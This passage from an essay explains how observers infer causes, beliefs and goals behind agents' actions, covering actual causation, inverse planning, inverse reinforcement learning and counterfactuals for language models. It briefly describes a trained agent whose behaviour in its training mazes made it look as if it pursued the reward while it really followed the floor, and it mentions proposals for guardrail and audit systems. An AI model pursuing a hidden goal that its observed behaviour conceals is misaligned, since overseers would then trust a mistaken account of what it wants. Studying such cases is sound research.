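- AC2: There is a set of variables *W* such that, if *W* kept the values it actually had and *X* took some other value *x*′, the action would not have occurred.
- AC3: No smaller part of *X* = *x* meets AC1 and AC2 by itself.

If *W* is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 excludes irrelevant factors from the cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

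In the porter's case, the alarm meets AC1 because it rang and he left. It fails AC2 on its own because the only other fact to hold fixed is the smoke, and with smoke in the building he leaves whether or not the alarm rings. The smoke alone fails AC2 for the same reason. With neither, he would have stayed at his desk, so the alarm and the smoke together meet AC2. They also meet AC3, because neither meets AC2 by itself. The actual cause is therefore the pair, and the alarm and the smoke are each only part of a cause.

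Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions, from 2001 and 2005, lead to a different result because they also allow an observer to set *W* to values it did not have, within certain limits. If the observer supposes there was no smoke, the choice depends on the alarm, so the alarm counts as a cause in its own right. The smoke also counts as a cause in its own right.

A more stubborn porter leaves only if he both hears the alarm and sees smoke. Under all three definitions, the alarm and the smoke are each a cause of his leaving. The earlier definitions therefore give the same list of causes for both porters, even though silencing the alarm would have kept only the stubborn one inside. The modified definition distinguishes the two cases, which seems more useful to anyone who wants to know how to change what an agent does.

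It also matters why the alarm rang. If the smoke set it off, the model includes the equation *Alarm* = *Smoke*. Removing the smoke would then also silence the alarm, and the original porter would stay, so the smoke is a but-for cause. The alarm is no longer part of a cause under the modified definition, though it remains a cause under the earlier ones.

### When one cause gets there first

Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. This is the standard example of pre-emption, in which one cause produces an effect before another can. The but-for test fails to identify Suzy's throw as a cause, since the bottle would have shattered without it.

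A model containing only the two throws and the bottle has the same form as the porter's equation, so it doesn't distinguish the two children's throws. Halpern adds a variable for each rock, recording whether it hits the bottle. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. In fact, Billy's rock did not hit. Holding that fact fixed and removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle intact, so her throw meets AC2. If one removes Billy's throw instead, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle whichever facts one holds fixed, so only her throw is the cause.

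The same can happen in the porter's mind. Suppose he hears the alarm and decides to leave, and only then notices the smoke, which would have made him leave if he had still been undecided. If we hold fixed that the smoke did not lead him to decide, he would have stayed had the alarm not rung, so the alarm is the cause and the smoke is not even part of one. To an observer on the street, this night looks the same as the night when he noticed both at once. The nights differ only in a latent variable, what led him to decide, and an observer whose model omits it will get one of them wrong.

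Adding variables can change whether a factor counts as a cause even if neither factor comes first. In another of Halpern's examples, lightning and an arsonist's match both set fire to a forest, and either would have been enough. In the simple model, each is only part of a cause. He then adds variables for whether the fire came from lightning alone, from the match alone or from both. Holding the first two at "no" and removing the lightning prevents the fire, so the lightning becomes a cause in its own right. Halpern considers this a feature, because anyone who includes such variables evidently cares how the fire came about. But two observers can therefore apply the definition correctly to the same action and name different causes.

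All three definitions agree about but-for causes. Many of their disagreements come from the imaginary situations that the earlier definitions allow:

- A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots the prisoner. Under the 2001 definition A's loading the gun is a cause of the death, because one may imagine that B shot and C did not. The 2005 and modified definitions exclude it.
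- An assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway. Under both earlier definitions the antidote is a cause of the man's survival, since one may imagine that there was poison. Under the modified definition it is not a cause, though the antidote and the assassin's restraint together are.

Before he modified the definition, Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, proposed repairing it by adding a theory of what is normal, so that far-fetched situations would not count. The modified definition needs this addition less often, but still needs it in some cases. Suppose the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has put in the antidote. All three definitions count the antidote as a cause of the man's survival, although the coffee would not have been poisoned without it. Halpern concedes that he knows of no convincing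 way to argue that any definition is the right one, and aims to show that his is useful.

### What the observer already knows

The actual causes of an action are the same for everyone who uses the same model, but what an observer needs to be told varies. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define explanation relative to what someone knows, which they represent as the set of contexts that person considers possible. A fact explains an action to that person under four conditions:

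- EX1: The action occurs in every context she considers possible, so she already accepts that it happened.
- EX2: In every one of those contexts where the fact is true, it is enough to cause the action.
- EX3: No smaller part of the fact meets EX2.
- EX4: The fact is false in at least one of those contexts and true in at least one, so that it is both news to her and possible.

Suppose the hiker goes left either because she wants to reach the hut and has seen the sign, or because she has come to see the waterfall. A watcher who knows only that she turned left can't explain the turn by the sign alone, because she may have read the sign but had no interest in the hut and turned for the waterfall. For him, the explanation is the sign together with her wish to reach the hut. For a second watcher, who already knows she is heading for the hut, the sign alone explains the turn. Her companion already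 knows everything about the case, so no fact meets EX4 and there is nothing left to explain.

This makes "identify" in the causal definition fairly exact. An explanation supplies what an observer is missing, and she has identified the causes once every context she still considers possible gives the same answer about them. The companion has identified them even though nothing counts as an explanation for her. However, the causal definition must also require explanations to be true. Halpern and Pearl's definition does not, though they point out that it easily could. Without this requirement, a watcher could rule out the true context, become certain of the waterfall, and still count as having identified the cause.

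Sometimes an explanation has to supply part of the model itself. In an example that Halpern and Pearl take from Peter Gärdenfors, Mr. Johansson has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who already knows about his job needs to be told how asbestos leads to cancer, while someone who knows of that link needs to be told where he worked. Likewise, someone may know that the sign was up and need to be told that this hiker obeys signs.

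Halpern and Pearl also allow partial explanations. In their example, Victoria has a tan and has been to the Canary Islands. The trip does not fully explain the tan, because it may have been cloudy there and she may have used a tanning salon. If the probability that it was sunny is 0.9, given her trip and her tan, the trip is a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9. Most explanations of people's choices are probably partial in this sense.

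Explanations can also be too easy to produce. If a television has no picture and nobody knows why, one can add a variable for the unknown reason, and that variable will then explain the missing picture. Halpern and Pearl compare this to explaining events by naming gods. An observer who says the hiker turned left "on a whim" may have done the same thing, unless he can say what else a whim would lead her to do.

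### Left rather than right, now rather than later

Even a short list of actual causes often contains more than the questioner wants. A journalist reportedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton answered, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed at all.

Miller (2018) adds such contrasts to structural causal models in *Contrastive Explanation*. He distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", where Q did not happen, from "Why P but Q?", where Q happened on another occasion or to someone else. Both rely on the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition. Under this condition, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q.

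At the fork, different contrasts pick out different causes:

- Why did she go left today but right last week? Last week there was no sign.
- Why did she go left while the man behind her went right? Both of them read the sign, so the sign makes no difference between them. He had come to photograph the broken bridge, and she wanted to reach the hut.

The sign and the goal are both actual causes of her turn, and the contrast determines which one to mention. The philosopher Dennis Temple objected that "Why P rather than Q?" only means "Why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary question about a combined fact. Lipton replied that answering that question would require a full explanation of both P and not-Q. Someone who asks why a barn burned down does not want to hear about the oxygen. Lipton seems right about what people want to know, but his reply doesn't show that oxygen was not a cause.

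What counts as a cause can depend on whether we are explaining an event or its timing. In an example from Halpern and Pearl, heavy rain soaks a forest in April, electrical storms follow in May and June, and the forest catches fire in June. Without the rain, it would have burned in May. On their analysis, the rain is a cause of the fire happening in June, but not of there being a fire. The storms are a cause of both.

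If a phone call keeps the hiker at the fork from four o'clock until ten past, the call is a cause of her turning left at ten past four rather than at four, but not of her turning left. An observer who asks "Why did she do that?" should therefore settle whether "that" includes the time. "She turned left" and "she turned left at ten past four" have different sets of causes, so the observer is not just selecting from one set.

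### Choices that involve chance

So far, every equation has fixed a single outcome. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) points out that most work on actual causation makes the same assumption. But an agent's policy can be random, which makes it less clear what the agent would have done if a factor had been different.

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, allows an equation to have several possible outcomes and replaces "would have been otherwise" with "might have been otherwise". For cases like Suzy and Billy, he looks for this weaker dependence in simplified versions of the model. In one such version, which cuts the link between Billy's rock and the bottle, the bottle shatters if Suzy's rock hits it and otherwise may or may not shatter. The bottle might have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause.

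Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a user asks a model what its favourite colour is, and it answers "Blue". What would it have answered if the user had asked about its favourite food?

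Beckers (2025) argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that one can find out what a model would have answered if asked about food by simply asking it about food. He calls this the simple semantics. The original answer, "Blue", carries no information about what the model would have answered to a different prompt, because a different prompt leads to new random draws. One run with the new prompt gives one answer that might have occurred, and many runs give the probabilities.

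Two other research groups, led by Chatzi and Ravfogel, treat the randomness in choosing each token as a hidden variable. The program adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The researchers work out which random numbers could have produced the actual answer, then reuse them with a changed prompt. This makes the new answer more likely to resemble the actual one.

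Beckers objects that the probabilities alone do not determine what the hidden variable would do. Suppose a program answers "yes" half the time to question 1 and half the time to question 2. The hidden variable could work in either of these ways:

- Half of its values give "yes" to both questions, and the other half give "no" to both.
- Half give "yes" to question 1 and "no" to question 2, and the other half do the reverse.

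Both versions fit every possible observation of how often the program says "yes". Suppose it answers "yes" to question 1. In the first version, it would certainly have said "yes" to question 2, and in the second it would certainly have said "no". Under the simple semantics, the probability that it would have said "yes" to question 2 is one half.

The way a program draws its tokens doesn't seem to settle this. Computers use a formula to produce numbers that look random, and a common method uses each number to pick a token from a list in a fixed order. Reordering the list would leave every probability unchanged but could alter what the program would have said with the same number, which doesn't seem to bear on why it answered as it did. Déletang and colleagues made the random seed an explicit variable in their simulator, which let them replay a run exactly and change one thing. This is convenient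 for experiments, but it does not show that the seed belongs in an explanation.

The simple semantics is also too permissive. If almost any output is possible after any prompt, then almost any change to a prompt means that the output might have been different, so the answer would count as depending on every comma. An observer needs to ask how much a change alters the probabilities. Beckers suggests a similar approach to explaining random outputs, which is to look for a small change to the prompt that makes a very different output likely. A method that favours outputs close to the actual one makes such changes harder to find.

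A language model's actions also raise the question of what counts as doing the same thing. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) describes a text game in which a program meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. Suppose we want to know what it would have done if it had met a lion instead, in a scene where option 2 is to face the animal. A method that works on tokens raises the probability of "2" because the program chose "2" before, so it predicts that the program would be brave with the lion even though it was cautious with the bear.

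Their method adds a variable for the meaning of the action, such as whether it is cautious or courageous. The researchers first infer the hidden chance factors behind the observed meaning. They then use these factors to predict the meaning of the action in the new situation, and choose among the actions there according to how well they fit the predicted meaning. In tests on a text game, short biographies and Reddit comments, the method kept the meaning of actual and counterfactual actions more consistent than a token-based method did.

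However, the method was designed to produce consistency, and nobody can check what the program would have done on that occasion. If the program is more cautious than the observer knew, hiding from the bear is evidence about how it would have responded to the lion. But if the observer already knows the program's probabilities in both scenes, and the program hid from the bear by luck, it is hard to see why that luck should carry over to the lion.

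Déletang and colleagues give an example in which it clearly makes sense to carry information over from an actual choice to a hypothetical one. An unknown agent enters one of two rooms, each containing a red and a green reward, and takes the red one. The researchers knew that the agent came from a population in which some agents preferred red and others green. They calculated a probability of 0.992 that it would also have taken red if the gate to the other room had been open instead. The first choice was informative because it revealed a lasting preference. They add that such claims would not be meaningful without a suitable population to compare the agent with.

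### How far back to go

Every cause of a choice has causes of its own. The hiker believed the bridge was down because he saw the sign, and a warden had put up the sign because of a storm. The causes closest to the choice are usually inside the agent, and leaving them out can mislead. For example, the climber's wish to be rid of his companion made him let go of the rope only because it made him ashamed.

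Khan (2022), in *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, goes a step further back and looks for the causes of an agent's goals and intentions. His example is a rescue drone that can fly to its destination through either of two intermediate points. Its most important goal is to reach the destination, and a less important one is to visit the first point on the way. A controller knows there is a thunderstorm over that point, but the drone doesn't. The drone can't fly to a place where it knows there is a storm, so if the controller tells it about this one, the less important goal becomes impossible and the drone intends only to reach its destination. The controller can also ask the drone to adopt a new goal.

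Such messages are actions, and in Khan's framework they can cause the drone's intentions and its subsequent actions. He distinguishes direct explanations of behaviour from indirect ones, which go through the mental states of the agents involved, and considers the indirect ones more useful. For example, "It knew about the storm" may be a good explanation of why the drone took the other route, but someone investigating the mission will want to know that the controller told it.

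Tracing a causal chain backwards one link at a time is risky, because dependence does not always carry over from link to link. In a mathematical example from Beckers, *X* equals *A* if *Z* is 1 and −*A* if *Z* is 0, and *Y* is the absolute value of *X*. *X* depends on *Z* and *Y* depends on *X*, but changing *Z* never changes *Y*. Halpern discusses an engineer who switches a train to the right-hand track. The two tracks meet again further on, and the train arrives just as it would have on the left. The switch determined which track the train took, and the train arrived by that track, but in the simplest model the switch is not a cause of its arrival.

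If the hiker took a bus to the valley because of a rail strike, but the train would have left her at the same stop at the same time, then the strike is part of how she reached the fork but did not cause her to go left. An observer who wants to include a distant factor should check whether changing it would have changed the choice itself, not only the next event in the chain.

How far back to trace the factors that pass this test depends on the question. If someone asks why the hiker went left today but right last week, the answer can stop at the sign, since the sign is what differed between the two days. Someone who already knows about the sign may be asking why it was there, and the answer is the storm. But if another person deliberately gave an agent its belief or goal, as the controller did, stopping at the agent's own mind would leave out that person's choice.

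## How can hidden beliefs and goals be inferred from an action?

To infer the hiker's belief and goal from what she did, the watcher on the ridge lists the hidden states that might lie behind her action and estimates how probable each would make it. He can then use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each hidden state is, given that she acted as she did:

*P*(*z* | *s*, *a*) ∝ *P*(*a* | *s*, *z*) × *P*(*z*)

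Here *z* is a latent variable, such as a goal, a belief or an ability, *s* is the situation and *a* is the action. The prior, *P*(*z*), is how probable the observer thought *z* was before seeing the action. The likelihood, *P*(*a* | *s*, *z*), is the probability that an agent with *z* would do *a* in that situation. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of *z* after seeing the action. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each hypothesis, then divides each product by their total so the posteriors sum to 1.

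The likelihood is the observer's model of the agent's policy. If that model is wrong, the posterior will probably be wrong too, even if the calculation is correct.

### A walk past a café

An office worker going out for coffee walks past a near café and goes into one further along the street. A colleague who sees this considers three hypotheses. The worker may prefer the far café. She may like both equally but believe the near one is closed. Or she may have no preference and no such belief, in which case she would usually stop at the near café and only occasionally walk past it, perhaps because she was on the phone.

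The next day the near café puts out a large "open" sign, and she walks past it again. The colleague's calculation for the two days looks like this:

| | Prior | Likelihood, day 1 | Posterior, day 1 | Likelihood, day 2 | Posterior, day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the far café | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| Believes the near café is closed | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Has no preference | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

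On day 1 the three products are 0.27, 0.19 and 0.05, and dividing each by their sum, 0.51, gives the posteriors. "No preference" goes from the most probable hypothesis before the walk to the least probable after it. But the walk barely helps distinguish the other two, because a worker would almost certainly walk past the near café whether they preferred the far one or thought the near one was closed.

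The sign lets the colleague tell the hypotheses apart. A worker who had skipped the near café only because she thought it was closed would now see that it was open and behave like someone with no preference, so the likelihood for that hypothesis falls from 0.95 to 0.1. He uses the posteriors from day 1 as his priors for day 2, and ends up fairly sure that she prefers the far café.

He can conclude this only if she saw the sign. If she was looking at her phone, her belief would not have changed and the likelihood would still be 0.95. The posteriors would then be 0.57, 0.42 and 0.01, and he would know little more about her preference than he did the day before.

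### How predictable the agent is

The colleague guessed his likelihoods. Researchers usually calculate them with a formula for an agent that is roughly rational but makes random errors:

*P*(*a* | *s*, *z*) ∝ exp(*β* *Q*ᵤ(*s*, *a*)), with *u* = *z*

*Q* measures how good the action is for an agent with hidden state *z*, after subtracting costs such as a longer walk. The number *β* sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. The agent chooses at random when *β* = 0 and almost always picks the best action when *β* is large.

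With two cafés, the formula makes the odds of choosing the far one equal to exp(*βd*), where *d* is how much better the far one is for her. A likelihood of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so at *β* = 1 the far café must be about 2.2 units better. Doubling *β* squares the odds, to 81 to 1. Squaring the odds for the other two likelihoods as well gives posteriors of 0.59, 0.40 and 0.01 after the first walk. Halving *β* instead gives 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24. At *β* = 0 she is equally likely to choose either café, so the colleague's posteriors equal his priors.

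So a more predictable agent's actions reveal more, and the colleague can soon rule out that she has no preference. But raising *β* does not help him tell the preference from the belief, because either would make walking past her best option. To do that, he needs a situation where the two lead to different actions, such as the one with the sign.

The formula covers random errors but not systematic ones, as *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) points out. For example, no value of *β* describes a hiker well if she always underestimates distances. One remedy is to model how the agent plans. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the agent has limited planning ability and replans as it goes. An observer can then infer the agent's goal even from a failed plan or a path that doubles back. In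 the paper's experiments, this method outperformed versions of Bayesian inference that lacked such a model.

### Dots in a maze

Psychologists call this inference inverse planning because it reverses planning, which goes from goals to actions. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people reason this way.

Sixteen participants watched animations of a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals, A, B and C. The researchers told them that the dot was an intelligent alien. The maze had a wall in the middle, which in some versions had a gap. Each animation stopped before the dot reached a goal, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, another sixteen participants saw the whole path before judging which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point.

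The researchers compared the average ratings with four models. Three of them used inverse planning with different assumptions about goals. The fourth was a simple rule that the dot is probably heading for whatever it has just moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each model and the participants, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| | Judging during the path | Judging afterwards |
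|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A final goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model because the two give the same answer on most paths. Their answers differ when the wall has a gap that offers a short cut to B. If the dot goes around the end of the wall instead, its latest steps may suit A and B equally well, but a dot that wanted B would have gone through the gap. Participants used this counterfactual to judge the dot's goal and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, whereas the simple rule rated them about equal.

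The results also show that how random an agent seems depends on which hidden states the observer considers. The model with one fixed goal fitted the ratings best at a low *β* of 0.5, because it could only explain detours as noise. The model with changing goals fitted best at 2.0 in the first experiment. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs back. She may be acting erratically, or she may have changed her mind or just finished an errand.

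### A student looks for lunch

The 2009 models assume that the agent can see the whole maze, so they cannot represent a worker who wrongly thinks a café is closed. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017).

In one study's main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, which has only two parking spots for them. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. Then he goes back to the Korean truck. Participants concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot, although that truck was nowhere in the scene.

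The model reaches this conclusion by applying Bayes' rule to several latent variables at once. The posterior for the student's beliefs, his desires, what he saw and the situation is proportional to the product of four terms:

- *P*(action | new belief, desires): what he does, given what he now believes and wants. This is the formula with *β*.
- *P*(new belief | what he saw, old belief): how looking changes his mind.
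- *P*(what he saw | situation): what is in his line of sight.
- *P*(old belief, desires, situation): the prior.

Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and original beliefs in 73 such scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 participants used only an agent's movements to work out where three food carts were. They knew that the agent preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A and B might be closed. In one scenario the agent looks at the north spot, goes on until he can see the west spot, then returns north and buys lunch there. Cart A must be in the west and closed, because if C had been there, he would have gone on to look for A in the east. So B is in the north, and C is in the east. Most participants and the model reached this answer.

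Baker and colleagues also tried the model with parts removed, and a rule based only on how the agent moved. These are the correlations with participants' judgements:

| | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

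Taking false beliefs out of the model also made it worse at inferring desires. This makes sense, since the student's trip around the building wouldn't show that he wanted Mexican food unless he thought he might find it there. The evidence on beliefs is weaker than it first looks, because the movement cues matched participants' belief ratings about as well as the full model did. However, the researchers had to fit the cues separately to each experiment, and their predictions mostly fell into two clusters.

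*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* lists later work in which inverse planning predicted how people judge groups of agents, emotions and agents who make mistakes, so the finding doesn't seem to be limited to mazes and food trucks. (*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) is itself a study of how people infer goals.)

All these results measure agreement with people's judgments, not accuracy about an agent. The animated characters had no real desires, so the participants' inferences could not be checked against them. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) uses the calculation to design animations, choosing movements that will lead viewers to infer that one character is helping another. Baker and colleagues note that people may assume others are rational in areas where those others are not. They think the inferences are more likely to be accurate for movement towards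 things like food, which people may well plan efficiently. They also left five scenarios out of their analysis because no rational agent would have behaved that way, so the correlations provide little evidence about how people explain irrational behaviour.

### Two doctors who decide too early

To learn about real agents, an observer needs a method that doesn't assume they plan well. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards an agent seems to be pursuing, mostly assumes that the agent is close to ideal. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) proposes a more general approach. The observer fixes some facts about the agent, such as what it ought to be aiming for, and infers others from its behaviour, such as how it distorts evidence. The observer has to fix some facts because too many combinations of goals and biases could explain the same behaviour.

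The tested version of the agent has three hidden traits. Flexibility is how readily it picks the best action, much like *β* above. Optimism is how strongly it favours accounts of the world that would suit it. Adaptivity is how easily it accepts surprising changes in its beliefs.

They simulated doctors who test a patient repeatedly before giving a diagnosis. Each test costs 1 point and is right 70% of the time. A correct diagnosis earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 36. If half of all patients are ill, two positive tests make illness 84% probable and three make it 93% probable. An unbiased doctor waits for three. Two biased doctors both declare the patient ill after two, but for different reasons:

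- The optimistic doctor overrates the test. If she took it to be right 80% of the time, for example, she would be 94% sure after two positives.
- The non-adaptive doctor weighs the tests correctly but requires less evidence before she stops.

Inverse reinforcement learning can't distinguish between two doctors who stop early because of different biases about evidence. It treats both as unbiased and looks for rewards that would make stopping early sensible. It estimated that a wrong diagnosis mattered 2.7 times as much as a correct one to the first doctor and 2.6 times as much to the second, give or take about 0.3. The true figure was 3.6 for both. It therefore explained two different mistakes about evidence in the same way, as the doctors caring less about a wrong diagnosis than they did. The method of Jarrett and colleagues distinguished the two biases.

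Jarrett and colleagues then applied their method to records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, looking at when doctors ordered brain scans. On a scale where 0 is neutral, the doctors' optimism was estimated at about 0.26 across all patients, but below 0.002 for women, for patients over 75 and for carriers of a gene that raises the risk. The researchers note that this is consistent with known risk factors. They knew the right answer for the simulated doctors because they had programmed it, but nobody knows how the real doctors weighed the evidence. They say that their numbers are an "as-if" interpretation of the doctors' behaviour and do not explain what happened in the doctors' heads.

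### Graphs of what an agent does

Another approach uses records of behaviour to build a diagram called a policy graph, without assuming anything about how the agent plans. An observer watches the agent and describes each situation with a few statements, such as "the soup is ready". Each point in the graph is a type of situation, and each arrow shows how often the observer saw the agent take a certain action there and which situation followed.

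Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, add intentions to these graphs. The observer proposes a desire the agent might have, such as delivering soup, and the method calculates a number for how far the agent intends to fulfil it at any moment. The observer can use these numbers to answer what the agent wants to do now, how it plans to do it and why it would take a particular action. If some of the behaviour has no apparent intention behind it, the observer can propose further desires and try again.

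The approach needs no access to the agent's program or rewards, so outsiders could use it to audit a system whose makers reveal nothing. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also measure how reliable the explanations are and how easily people can understand them, two qualities that tend to conflict. They admit that attributing intentions may not be completely right formally, but consider it useful because people do it all the time.

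Déletang and colleagues' agent A followed the floor of its maze rather than the reward pill. If an observer built a policy graph from mazes like those the agent had trained in and suggested that it wanted the pill, the graph would almost perfectly confirm this mistaken suggestion. Adding the type of floor to the graph would not help unless the graph also covered mazes where following the floor did not lead to the pill.

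### A system that proposes theories

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system based on inferring hidden causes, as a safer alternative to AI agents that pursue goals of their own. One part of the system would generate theories to explain its data, and another would use those theories to answer questions.

In terms of Bayes' rule, *z* is now a whole theory of how some part of the world works, which can include what the people in it believe and want. The system would not have to settle on one theory. It could answer a question by averaging over all of them:

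*P*(answer | data) = Σ *P*(answer | theory) × *P*(theory | data)

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum use the same kind of sum to predict a dot's next moves, averaging over the goals it might have.

Bengio and colleagues propose an AI system that explains what people do instead of imitating it. Suppose a hiker writes in a hut's guest book that she took the left path for the view. A program trained to imitate guest books would learn to write similar entries, while one trained to explain them would look for the entry's hidden causes. Perhaps she wanted to see the view, or perhaps she misread the map and didn't want to admit it. The program would give each theory a probability, and a reader could see which causes it had considered. Bengio and colleagues expect such theories to tend to be interpretable, like those of human scientists. They also suggest using the system as a guardrail that estimates how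 likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

This is a research plan, so its claims about interpretability still need testing. According to Bengio and colleagues, the training would have a single best solution, and more computing power would bring the system closer to it. But that solution is a set of probabilities. If two theories explain the data equally well, as "it wants the pill" and "it follows the floor" do in agent A's training mazes, the best the system can do is keep both, which would still be more useful to an investigator than a confident wrong answer.

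### From predicting an action to causing it

Bayes' rule applies equally well to a variable that doesn't cause the action. Suppose regular customers of the far café carry a loyalty card, and 90% of people with the card walk past the near café. The colleague could replace "prefers the far café" with "carries the card" in the first row of his table, keep the same numbers, and get the same posteriors. The card predicts her walk as well as her preference does, but taking it out of her bag presumably wouldn't change where she goes, because her preference led her both to carry the card and to walk past the near café.

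To conclude that *z* caused the action, the colleague needs a causal assumption about the likelihood. It must state what the worker would do under an intervention on *z*, and not only what people with *z* usually do:

*P*(*a* | *s*, do(*z*)) = *P*(*a* | *s*, *z*)

This holds if nothing else that influences her choice is correlated with *z*. It fails for the card because the preference is correlated with it. The formula with *β* has the assumption built in, since it describes an agent that acts *because of* its goals and beliefs. A good fit to behaviour does not show that the assumption is true.

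An intervention can test an inferred belief or goal. The "open" sign is a good test if the near café put it out for reasons unrelated to the woman. If the café puts it out only on Fridays, and she meets a friend at the far café every Friday, then her walking past it is weak evidence of which coffee she prefers. In the doctors' case, an investigator could show both of them the diagnostic test's true accuracy. The optimistic doctor should then start waiting for a third result, while the non-adaptive doctor should carry on as before because she already knew the accuracy. Those responses would be much stronger evidence that the inferred traits had caused their early diagnoses.

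The true cause must also be among the hypotheses. Suppose the worker is avoiding someone who works at the near café, which would make her walk past it with probability 0.95 on either day. If the colleague had given this explanation a prior of 0.1 and reduced his other priors in proportion, the final probability that she prefers the far café would have been 0.66 instead of 0.91. He could not have detected the omission from his original calculation, because the posteriors add up to 1 whatever he leaves out.

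Even a correct causal model of the worker may not identify the actual cause of her choice on a given day. She may usually go to the far café because she prefers it, but on day 1 she may have gone only to return an umbrella. Similarly, the hiker wanted to see the waterfall but did not turn left for that reason.

The three hypotheses also leave out the possibility that two of them were both true. On day 1 the worker may have preferred the far café and also believed that the near one was closed. If either would have been enough to make her walk past, and both were on her mind, then the two together were the cause under Halpern's modified definition. When she passes the sign on day 2, the colleague learns that she probably prefers the far café, but not whether she had also believed on day 1 that the near one was closed.

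## When does behaviour fail to reveal its cause?

If two causes would produce exactly the same behaviour, an observer can't learn which one is at work by watching the agent, however long they watch. Any given action is equally probable under both causes, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them stay at the observer's prior odds. A latent variable is identifiable from a given kind of data if enough of that data would single out its value. Many beliefs and goals are not identifiable from behaviour alone.

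*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) is an early example. It tries to find the reward function behind an agent's behaviour, which gives each action in each situation a number for how good it is for the agent. The paper first describes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. One of them is zero everywhere, because if every action earns nothing, no policy is better than another. From the rest, the paper chooses the one under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin, but the behaviour doesn't show that this choice is correct.

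### Two dogs with the same habits

An observer can easily rule out the zero reward if the agent makes random errors, but makes them less often when they would lose more reward, as in the formula with *β*, because an agent with nothing to gain would then choose at random. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out what remains unknown about an agent that errs this way, even when the observer knows its policy and environment perfectly.

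Suppose that every hour a dog stands in a hall and chooses between a garden door and a kitchen door. It chooses the garden door 75% of the time. Its *β* is 1 and its discount factor is 0.5, which means that a reward one step later counts half as much. Two explanations fit equally well:

- The dog likes the garden door itself, perhaps for its smell. Choosing that door is worth 1.1 units more than choosing the other.
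- The dog likes the garden. An hour there is worth 2.2 units more than an hour in the kitchen, but this reward comes one step after the choice, so it counts as 1.1.

Either way, the odds of choosing the garden door are exp(1.1), or 3 to 1. More hours in the hall would never separate the two explanations, but some changes would. These are the probabilities that the dog chooses the garden door:

| | Likes the door | Likes the garden |
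|---|---|---|
| Original situation | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A more patient dog, with discount factor 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| The garden door leads to the kitchen half the time | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Last choice before bed, with no hour in the garden to follow | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Cao and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity is always present. For a given policy *π*, every reward function of the following form produces exactly that policy:

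*R*(*s*, *a*) = *λ* log *π*(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − *γ* Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′)

Here *γ* is the discount factor, *λ* is 1/*β*, and the sum runs over the situations *s*′ that might follow. The function *v* gives how much the agent expects to gain from each situation onwards, and the observer can choose it freely. With *n* situations and *k* actions there are *nk* rewards to find, but the policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, so *n* remain free. The dog has three situations (the hall, the garden and the kitchen) and four rewards (one for each of the two doors, one for an hour in the garden and one for an hour in the kitchen). Its policy supplies only one number, the 75%, so three of the four rewards are free.

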